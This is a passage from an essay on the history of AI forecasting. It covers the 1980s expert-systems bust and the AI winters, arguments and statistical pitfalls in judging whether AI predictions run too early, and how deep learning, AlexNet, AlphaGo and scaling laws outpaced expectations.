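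B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State criticized the technical assumption behind the boom. He said people had seen a few successful systems and concluded that more of the same on faster machines would be enough: "Let's run 30,000 rules." He expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.

John McDermott, R1's creator, doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. Buyers might find that a system made mistakes or was harder to build than they had thought, but he expected them to become better informed and try again as long as a reasonable share of projects succeeded. Someone in the audience asked for examples of successful systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". He named several but could not say how much money they were saving.

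DARPA's representative, Ron Ohlander, predicted a shakeout among the companies and continued support from the government. When asked about the speech recognition program that DARPA had dropped in the 1970s, he said the chance of that happening again was "nil". A manager from a large corporation said its AI group was already trying to stop using the term "AI".

The transcript in McDermott and colleagues shows that the field's veterans had learned from earlier disappointments to distrust high expectations, but not that they foresaw the winter. Schank was the only panelist who forecast serious trouble. The panelist who described the winter in detail thought it improbable, and the only one who spoke for a funding agency was confident that the money would continue.

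### How the boom ended

#### Writing the rules

The first difficulty was getting knowledge out of experts. John McDermott began work on R1 in December 1978 with five or six days of instruction and two manuals. After four months he had fewer than 200 rules about VAX computers, enough for only the simplest orders. R1 could handle complex orders only after another four months of corrections from experts.

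Eight months is not long, but VAX configuration was an unusually favorable subject, with written manuals and answers that experts could check. Chandrasekaran told the 1984 panel that some people built impressive systems while others, using the same tools, could not, and that the skill was hard to teach. Polit says DEC tried to teach it through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Graduates were expected to support systems, not to do AI research.

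#### Cases outside the rules

Expert systems also failed on cases outside their narrow field. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explain in *Expert Systems* that the systems knowledge engineers built with experts relied mostly on what the experts had told the engineers and on ready-made problem-solving tactics. More ambitious programs worked in such small steps that they were usually too slow for large practical problems.

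A working expert system therefore had little else to use when its rules were inadequate. Suppose DEC introduced a multiplexer that needed its own power supply. The four rules above would put it in the backplane without one and report no problem, but a technician who understood electricity would notice that the power supply was missing.

Doug Lenat's Cyc project aimed to supply the missing common sense. Lenat estimated that people would need about 2,000 person-years to write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Haigh reports that it never achieved this larger goal.

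#### Keeping the rules up to date

Even inside its field, an expert system needed constant attention. XCON had to follow every change in DEC's products, and it kept growing:

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| June 1980 | 772 |
| About 1981 | About 1,000 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40% to 50% of the system's product knowledge changed each year. If the same share of the 6,200 rules needed revision, DEC had to change 48 to 60 rules a week. When John McDermott was building R1 with the experts' help, he added fewer than 20 a week.

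Each change could also affect other rules. In the 1980 version, each of the 666 rules could set off an average of three others, making about 2,000 links. At the same average, 6,200 rules would have almost 19,000. XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it had become so hard to change that DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. At a generous estimate of $150,000 each, they would have cost about $9 million a year, which a company saving $40 million could easily afford. But one such employee would have cost more than the $100,000 that an average Du Pont system saved. An expert system therefore had to be either very valuable or small enough to need little upkeep, and many were neither. Haigh adds that most companies struggled to learn to use the software they had bought, and that a shortage of specialists had driven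 up wages.

He contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store business records in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed, and startups with university connections brought them to market. Yet companies such as Oracle prospered from them while the market for expert system software collapsed. So the novelty and academic origins of expert systems cannot explain why they failed.

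#### Cheaper computers

By 1987, ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun, and even some desktop computers, could run Lisp programs about as well as specialized Lisp machines for much less money. The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, disappeared within a year or so, and most of the specialist Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s.

This hurt investors but helped anyone who wanted to run an expert system. Du Pont's head of AI told Time that the company was using so many because the technology had become affordable and even the most sophisticated systems were available on personal computers. The Lisp machine makers failed because general-purpose computers were improving quickly, so their failure is weak evidence about whether AI was advancing slowly.

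#### The end of the government programs

DARPA abandoned the autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, a little over three years after Ohlander's reassurance. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office that year, thought expert systems were merely clever programming and cut AI funding severely. Reagan-era budget cuts added to the pressure. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history quoted by Haigh, says DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". They moved the agency's computer research toward high-performance machines for numerical work.

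Some of the program's projects succeeded. Speech recognition advanced well, and Carnegie Mellon's Navlab laid foundations for later self-driving vehicles. A planning system called DART helped organize military transport in the 1991 Gulf War. By a widely repeated estimate, DART had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous thirty years.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992. According to a *New York Times* report from that June, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project had missed many of its goals and produced technology that the country's computer industry did not want. The government offered to give the software away. The project's technical approach had seemed sensible in 1982, but the industry had since moved in another direction.

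The engineers did build much of what they had designed. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, describes machines with about 1,000 processors in total, on which some programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, also praised the "enormous gains" from parallel processing. But the project came nowhere near conversation or human-like reasoning, the goals that had alarmed Americans.

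Most of Drew McDermott's scenario came true, but Japan's government started another computing program and DEC kept XCON. Haigh therefore slightly exaggerates in writing that events followed the scenario "just as described".

### What people had overestimated

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about profitable programs for narrow tasks, not human-level AI, though he calls the evidence mixed. Daniel Crevier, who later wrote a history of the field, remembered thinking then that broad AI might be many years away but that programs that captured an expert's decisions were almost within reach. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with talk of a possible breakthrough but was mostly about how hard it was to build even simple programs.

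Muehlhauser's collection has three forecasts of human-level AI from this period, two from Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. These also had little to do with expert systems. Both men extended the trend in computing power until it matched their estimates of the human brain's.

In business, people overestimated how many jobs would repay the cost of an expert system and how easily companies could maintain one. These were errors about deployment, as XCON itself did what its makers had promised. In the government programs, DARPA and Japan's planners also overestimated what machines would be able to do.

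The collapse was good evidence against reaching human-level AI through hand-written rules. If thousands of rules could barely keep up with one company's product list, writing down everything an adult knows was unlikely to work. But the collapse was weak evidence about how long other methods would take. Hardly anyone had forecast human-level AI, so the collapse did not refute a popular forecast either.

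### Two decades of slump

Haigh calls this the real AI winter. His evidence for its length comes partly from a large collection of English-language texts, in which mentions of artificial intelligence fell steeply during the 1990s. By 2010 they were less than a third as frequent as at their peak and still declining. Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 1994, but no award from 1995 to 2010 went to work in AI.

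Both measures reflect the field's reputation more than its activity, and researchers had good reason to avoid a term that put off funders. Haigh cautions that AI probably survived better in teaching and research than the decline in mentions suggests. A 1991 model curriculum from ACM and the IEEE Computer Society included AI and robotics among ten subject areas for every computer science student, though it gave them only nine hours of lectures. The slump may also have been largely confined to the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

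Neural network research continued too, mostly under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", because AI had come to mean symbolic AI. Elaine Rich gave the subject two sentences in a leading AI textbook of 1983. She wrote that none of the many attempts to build learning programs from random networks had met with "any degree of success", so she would not discuss them further. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their paper on backpropagation in 1986.

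## How two disappointments became a general rule

While neural networks improved under other names, AI researchers grew wary of predicting when machines would match people. The histories Muehlhauser read seem to agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be. Danny Hillis found MIT's laboratory booming in 1974, but when he returned a few years later as a graduate student, he noticed that "the problems were looking more difficult".

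John McCarthy's forecasts show the change. According to Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. A 1977 article quotes him as wanting "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and expecting the work to take five to 500 years.

Researchers also had financial and reputational reasons to be cautious. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability". Patrick Winston, who ran the MIT laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funds were scarce researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he worried that the new fad would end in another great disappointment. After the second winter, researchers could lose grants and respect by predicting an early date for advances in AI, but they risked neither by predicting a late date or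 none at all.

Some researchers also stopped using the field's name. John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in 2005 that computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) write in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they left the term out of their questions for experts in 2012 and 2013 because familiar terms would associate the survey with particular groups or opinions.

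The organizers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, held for the fiftieth anniversary of AI's founding workshop, asked people for the earliest date when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years, another 41% said never, and only 7% said within 25 years. In Michie's 1972 poll, which asked a somewhat less demanding question, 27% had said within 20 years. McCarthy said at a conference in 2006 that the original workshop had fallen short of his hopes mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

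It was reasonable for researchers to learn to be careful with their own forecasts, but the lesson also became a reason to discount other people's. The Open Philanthropy Project, the grantmaker for which Muehlhauser carried out his study, had encountered the view that past hype made current projections likely to be over-optimistic too.

### The best arguments for expecting delay

#### Moravec's paradox

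In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could do well at checkers or intelligence tests, which adults find hard, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless even though they take enormous computation. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

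This is Moravec's paradox, and it suggests why people expect too much of AI. They see a machine do something difficult and assume that the easy parts will soon follow. Moravec himself did not think human-level AI was very far off. In 1999 he wrote in *Scientific American* that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

#### Brooks on errors of prediction

Rodney Brooks, who had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, came closer to stating the slower-than-expected rule outright. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), he wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s, and that he believed they were doing so "again now". He added that they were probably underestimating its long-term prospects, but also how long the long term would be.

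Several of his seven errors can lead an honest observer to expect too much. One is to infer competence from performance. A person who labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park" also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people can't eat one, but the image-labeling programs of 2017 lacked this knowledge. People also hear that a machine is "learning" and assume it learns the way a person does, although the word covers many different abilities.

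Brooks also warned against trusting exponential growth. An iPod that cost $400 or less held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. If the trend had continued, the 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes. The top iPhone that year had 256, because hardly anyone needed more. People also forget how slowly businesses replace equipment. New factories in 2017 still ran on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and one major manufacturer aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

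Claude Shannon had drawn the opposite lesson in 1963. He wrote that people's predictions are usually "far too conservative" because they extend trends in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. Forecasts can be too optimistic or too conservative, and a forecaster who knows this still can't tell which way to move a particular date.

Much of Brooks's case rested on his judgment that deep learning's success was "an isolated event", thirty years in the making. He saw no law that would make such events regular. In a longer version of the essay, Brooks (2017) added that no program understood a page of code as well as a student does after one month of a first programming class. That was a fair description of 2017 but a poor guide to the next decade. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledged real progress in coding assistants, though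 he called the field narrow.

The scorecard reviews dated predictions that Brooks published on the first day of 2018. He judged that the predictions, which cover cars and spaceflight as well as AI, had held up pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He had predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction, while admitting that he had no idea what the new thing would be. But large language models are deep learning systems, as his own description of them makes clear, so the prediction as originally worded has not yet come true.

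Brooks's latest argument is mostly about deployment. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, his August 2026 post, estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, after which major improvements may come every six months. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread and hardware even longer, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, a reply evidently written by Brooks called this the mistake of thinking "this time is different". His argument still allows for rapid gains in capability.

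Brooks remains doubtful about robots, where Moravec's paradox still applies. In mid-2026 he reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no lab had demonstrated a robot that could get around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter.

#### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, set out a more systematic explanation in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She traced the field's cycles of optimism and disappointment to four mistaken beliefs:

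- Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so any success at one task is progress toward a general mind. This is the first-step fallacy again.
- Things that are easy for people are easy for machines, and hard things are hard. Moravec's paradox contradicts this.
- A program has the ability that its name suggests. Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". A program can pass a test called "reading comprehension" without comprehending as a reader does.
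- Intelligence is all in the brain. If understanding also depends on having a body, estimates of the brain's computing power don't show what a machine would need.

These beliefs would explain why a forecast was too early, but they don't show that any particular forecast is too early. Someone could hold all four and still predict too late a date because they hadn't noticed how fast some method was improving. The first criticism is also somewhat weaker now that one language model does many jobs that used to need separate programs. In 2023 Mitchell and her colleague David Krakauer wrote that researchers were divided over whether such models understand language, and called for a science that could distinguish different modes of understanding.

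#### Hanson's informal survey

From about 2012, the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, asked experienced researchers how far their own subfields had moved toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. The typical answer was 5% to 10%, and hardly anyone had noticed the pace increasing. At a constant pace, a subfield that has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years needs another 180, and one that has covered 5% needs another 380. AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, left the survey out of the chart in its *Update on all the AI predictions* because Hanson had not asked directly for dates.

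An advantage of Hanson's approach is that he asked people about work they had watched closely. But the sample was small, and the percentages were fractions of a distance that nobody had measured. The result also depends heavily on the pace staying constant. A subfield that covered 7% in twenty years would need another 266 years at that pace, but only about 38 if the pace began to double every decade. The researchers he asked had seen no such acceleration, but most of the years they were describing came before deep learning's breakthrough in 2012. Hanson kept to his view in a 2016 blog post titled "This AI Boom Will Also Bust".

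### Counting past forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines how people had forecast AI, using 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, and used his judgment on phrases such as "within thirty years".

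In 34 of the 95 forecasts, human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years in the future, although almost two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside that range. The share within the range was 34% among experts and 39% among non-experts, and 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern, so experts seemed to have no special insight. The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive around the time of their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

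Armstrong and Sotala recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any date, not moving forecasts later. On this advice, someone who expected human-level AI between 2030 and 2050 would have to take both the 2020s and the 2070s more seriously. The result became simpler as it spread. Müller and Bostrom wrote that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks.

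The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column the paper used recorded whether a forecast rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. Brooks, Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had shared their data.

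Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by type of forecaster. The table separates researchers working directly toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a small minority at the time, from other AI researchers.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
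| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are tiny (13% is probably one person in eight). Armstrong still saw a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except the "others". But such forecasts were about twice as common among AGI researchers as among other AI researchers, so the results from a collection of forecasts depend a good deal on who made them.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough revision, which removed duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and large surveys that the original had entered as single predictions, apparently including Michie's. The revision also added some missing forecasts, for a total of 65. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All of them predicted a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

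Forecasts made before and after 2000 gave similar waits. This is some evidence for the slower-than-expected rule, because if people in 1990 and in 2010 both expect to wait thirty years, the expected date has slipped by twenty. However, the earlier and later forecasters were mostly different people, and most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another.

### Who made the forecasts, and which ones people remember

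Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts into groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 from a fairly tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them through the same mailing lists. Another 23 came from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The remaining 19 fit none of these groups. (Muehlhauser gives 29, but a total of 65 requires 19.)

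The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which one of those futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had cofounded, commissioned the search. MIRI also created the website that carried most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

The collection has the fewest forecasts from the period where the rule most needs evidence. It includes only three from between 1971 and 1992, too few to show that people before the second winter widely expected human-level AI and were wrong.

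Early dates also get into print more easily. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* asks readers to imagine ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will probably leave it out. People who collect predictions can also miss the cautious side of a public disagreement. The original data included a bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of human-like conversation, by 2029, but listed Ray Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction and omitted Mitchell Kapor's "no". When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates up to about a decade later.

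The caution that followed the winters probably made this bias worse. Once most researchers had stopped predicting dates, most of the available predictions came from enthusiasts. When those predictions failed, they seemed like the whole field's failures, which gave everyone else another reason to keep quiet.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses a related argument to estimate how much to correct AI forecasts. Optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts concluded from gaps like this one that published predictions were probably too early "by roughly decades".

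But a gap between two groups' forecasts shows only that they disagree. AI Impacts acknowledged that the AGI researchers might have known something the others did not. The whole gap is the AGI researchers' error only if the later date is right, and nobody could check that before human-level AI arrived.

### Why every forecast that has come due looks too early

Even a complete and unbiased collection of predictions would be hard to score, because human-level AI has not yet happened. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that the observations stop before the outcome is known. Suppose that machines reach some milestone in 2030, and that in 1970 two groups of 100 people predicted when it would happen, with one group tending to guess early and the other late.

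| Predicted date | Early-leaning group | Late-leaning group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 60 | 10 |
| 2010 to 2029 | 20 | 10 |
| After 2030 | 20 | 80 |

By the start of 2010, 60 forecasts from the early-leaning group and 10 from the late-leaning group have come due, and all of them have failed because their dates were too early. The difference between the groups becomes clear after 2030, when 80 of the early-leaning group's dates have proved too early and 80 of the late-leaning group's too late. Someone following the rule in 2010 would have seen that every late-leaning forecast to come due had failed, and would have added years to the group's forecasts, most of which were already too late.

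Armstrong and Sotala's 15 failed forecasts have the same weakness. Human-level AI did not exist, so every forecast whose date had passed was bound to have failed, and the other 80 were still open.

Fifteen failed forecasts are also less impressive than they sound. If fifteen forecasts about unrelated events each had an even chance of coming true, all fifteen would fail only once in 32,768 tries, but if they all gave the same year for the same event, they would all fail half the time. Real forecasts of human-level AI give different years for the same event, so their failures are far from independent.

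Some evidence remains usable despite censoring if a survey records everyone's answer, including the late ones, as Michie's did in 1972. More than half of his respondents expected human-level machines within 50 years. No such machines existed by 2022, so most of the group was too early, whether or not those who expected a longer wait turn out to be right. The rule is therefore right about the typical specialist of 1972, though nobody can yet say how many years too early that specialist's prediction was.

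Censoring also favors skeptics, whose records can look excellent simply because little has happened yet. In many of his 2018 predictions, Brooks said an event would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year. He predicted people on Mars no earlier than 2032 and a permanent colony there no earlier than 2036. He now thinks both dates were "wildly optimistic", yet expects to mark them as "not wrong" when the years arrive.

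### Two failures of one method

Another weakness in the inference from the winters to later AI is that both periods of high expectations relied mainly on symbolic AI. Suppose someone in 2012 is choosing between two explanations of the winters. The first is that people always expect too much, so every wave of enthusiasm has a 90% chance of ending in disappointment. The second is that symbolic AI was at fault, and any new method has an even chance of disappointing.

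In an example with invented numbers, two waves that used unrelated methods would both disappoint 81% of the time under the "people" explanation and 25% of the time under the "method" explanation. Someone who began with even odds should then give the "people" explanation a 76% chance. But if two waves that share a method always succeed or fail together, both disappoint 50% of the time under the "method" explanation, and the chance of the "people" explanation falls to 62%. The first winter alone would have justified 64%, so the second adds nothing to the case for that explanation. Whatever the numbers, a method's second failure is always weaker evidence about other methods than the failure of a new method would be.

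Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes hard work and money, from insight, which takes an idea nobody has had yet. People forecast grind fairly well and insight badly. Symbolic AI had stalled because it lacked new insights, so its failure could not show how far another method would get through grind.

A defender of the rule can reply that neural networks had also disappointed people in the 1960s, and that the pressures Winston described encourage exaggeration whatever the method. These are good reasons to distrust a promoter's date, but much weaker reasons to distrust the researchers at Dartmouth in 2006, four-fifths of whom had answered "more than 50 years" or "never". Anyone who moved those researchers' dates even later was correcting for Herbert Simon's optimism, which the researchers did not share.

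## Why deep learning advanced faster than the rule allowed

Backpropagation, the method that ended the run of disappointments, was already in print when the second winter began. Changing most AI researchers' minds about it took another 26 years and far more data and compute.

### Features that nobody writes

A person can work out by hand the extra units a network needs for XOR, but not the thousands it needs to tell a spaniel from a retriever. Backpropagation finds those units by repeatedly correcting the network's errors.

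A chain of two weights shows how training reduces error. An input of 1 passes through a first weight of 0.5 and a second of 0.4, so the output is 0.2. The right answer is 1, so the squared error is 0.64. Calculus gives the rate at which a slight increase in each weight cuts the error, which is 0.8 per unit for the second weight and 0.64 for the first. The rate for the first weight depends on the second weight, because the first affects the output only through the second. If the program raises each weight by a tenth of its rate, the weights become 0.564 and 0.48, the output rises to 0.27 and the squared error falls to 0.53. Training repeats this step over millions of weights and examples.

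The middle units come to respond to whatever improves the final answer. In a network trained on photographs, the first layer usually picks out edges and patches of color, and later layers combine these into textures and parts of objects. Before 2012, most computer vision researchers designed such features themselves and used learning only for the last step.

### AlexNet

Networks with many layers needed more examples and more compute than researchers had in 1986. Both came from outside neural network research. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and from 2010 a yearly contest used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Makers of video game hardware had developed graphics processors, which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and training a network consists mostly of this kind of arithmetic.

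Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the 2012 contest with AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights in eight layers. They trained it for five to six days on two gaming processors. The contest's main measure, top-5 error, is the share of photographs whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%.

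| Year | Winner's top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |

Someone in 2011 who assumed the previous year's gain of 2.4 points would repeat every year would have expected AlexNet's score in about 2016. By then, neural networks had cut the error to a quarter of AlexNet's.

### AlphaGo and the search explosion

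The board game Go was a hard test for the old methods. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining 3.9 billion positions, compared with 810,000 in the chess example. Judging who is winning in the middle of a game is also hard, because the number of pieces each side has is a poor guide.

The best Go programs used Monte Carlo search, which plays out thousands of partly random games from a position and favors the moves that win most often, instead of judging the position itself. In IEEE Spectrum (2014), programmers from the University of Alberta described how their program Fuego had put the professional Chou Chun-hsun in serious trouble in 2009, though it was programmed with only the basic rules. That game was played on a small board, and on the full board programs still needed a head start to beat professionals.

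In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating a top player without a handicap might take another ten years, though he said he did not like to make predictions. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had also estimated about ten years.

AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* recounts. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. "It happened faster than I thought," Coulom, a Go programmer, told *Wired*, as quoted by Angela Guess. David Fotland, another Go programmer, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

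Hsu's date was nearly right, although he had expected Monte Carlo search, which AlphaGo relied on, to play no significant part. Coulom's date was about eight years too late, even though he understood the method better and had seven more years of evidence.

AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. The first, trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, estimates how likely a good player is to choose each move, and the search concentrates on the likely ones. The second, trained on games that AlphaGo played against itself, estimates the chance of winning from a given position, so the search can stop early. If the first network narrows 250 moves to five, looking four moves ahead takes 625 positions instead of 3.9 billion. Chess programs of the 1960s also considered only a few promising moves, but programmers had to write the rules for choosing them. In 2017 a later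 version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

### What became of the old obstacles

Learning reduced the combinatorial explosion but did not remove it. NP-complete problems are as hard as ever in the worst case, and a network that narrows the search can miss a decisive move. Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo came from a move that the program had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

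AI developers have mostly stopped extracting rules from experts. A specialist who marks an answer wrong no longer has to explain which of 6,200 rules needs changing. But AI companies still need specialists' knowledge, which they buy as problems, model answers and grades. Surge AI, which sells such material, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

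Deep learning systems are brittle in a different way from expert systems. An expert system was useless outside its narrow field, while a language model can give a sensible answer on almost any subject, but its mistakes are harder to foresee. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network mislabel a photograph, and language models still state invented facts as fluently as true ones. Learning has made failures rarer, but they are still hard to predict, which matters more in a hospital than in a game of Go.

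Language models gained common sense largely as a by-product of learning to predict text. Doug Lenat had expected people to spend 2,000 person-years writing it down. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test based on an example by Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. The program must identify what is too big in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% of such questions right, little better than guessing. By 2019 a language model with some extra training got about 90%. Common sense about the physical world is further behind, as Rodney Brooks's observation about robots in ordinary homes suggests.

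### The scaling law

Learned features explain why neural networks worked, but not why they improved so fast for so long. Much of that came from a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that the error fell along smooth curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

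*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

- *C* is the compute used in training. The same form works for the size of the model or the amount of data.
- *L*(*C*) is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text in material it has not seen.
- *L*∞ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* is a constant that sets how much removable error there is when *C* equals 1.
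- α is the exponent, which sets how quickly the removable error shrinks.

Suppose that *L*∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.15, close to values that DeepMind researchers found in 2022, and that compute is measured in units that make *A* equal to 1.

| Compute | Removable error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.95 |

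Each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining reducible error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Kaplan's exponents as 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data, which means a tenfold increase in model size cuts the loss by 16% and a tenfold increase in data cuts it by 20%.

A lower loss on general text reflects better grammar, more facts and better arithmetic all at once, while a deeper search improved only a program's chess. These returns still look poor, and not obviously better than those of a chess program that needs 900 times the work to look two moves further ahead. But Kaplan's group had compared models of many sizes, which guarded against the first-step fallacy and let a developer estimate the gain before paying for it.

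The law gives a model's average error, but not the loss at which the model will start to write working programs. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. The 2020 paper advised developers to spend too much of their compute on model size and too little on data. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), DeepMind's correction two years later reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on the scale of the model.

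### How fast effective compute grows

Better software lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers therefore multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute. A developer who doubles both training compute and efficiency has four times the effective compute.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the cost of training the leading language models grows 3.5-fold a year, and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. The fivefold figure therefore already includes the growth in spending, and adding that growth separately would count it twice.

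Growth in efficiency is much less certain. According to MIT CSAIL, a 2024 study estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, one of that study's lead authors, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that his best guess was a factor of ten each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

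| Yearly growth | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 5× | 5× |
| Software efficiency | 2× | 10× | 50× |
| Effective compute | 10× | 50× | 250× |

In the example above, a fiftyfold increase cuts the removable error by 44% in a year, while fivefold growth in compute alone would cut it by 21%. By contrast, XCON's stock of rules took seven years to grow eightfold.

The two factors are not independent, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models. Even with a generous allowance for innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Much of the gap comes from methods whose advantage grows with scale. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as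 efficient as an older design with a small amount of compute, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the rest. If companies stopped buying more compute, efficiency would probably grow more slowly too.

### Forecasts based on hardware

Some forecasters, such as Hans Moravec and David Waltz in the 1980s, had already based their forecasts on computing power. The AI winters barely affected their argument, because chips kept improving through both winters.

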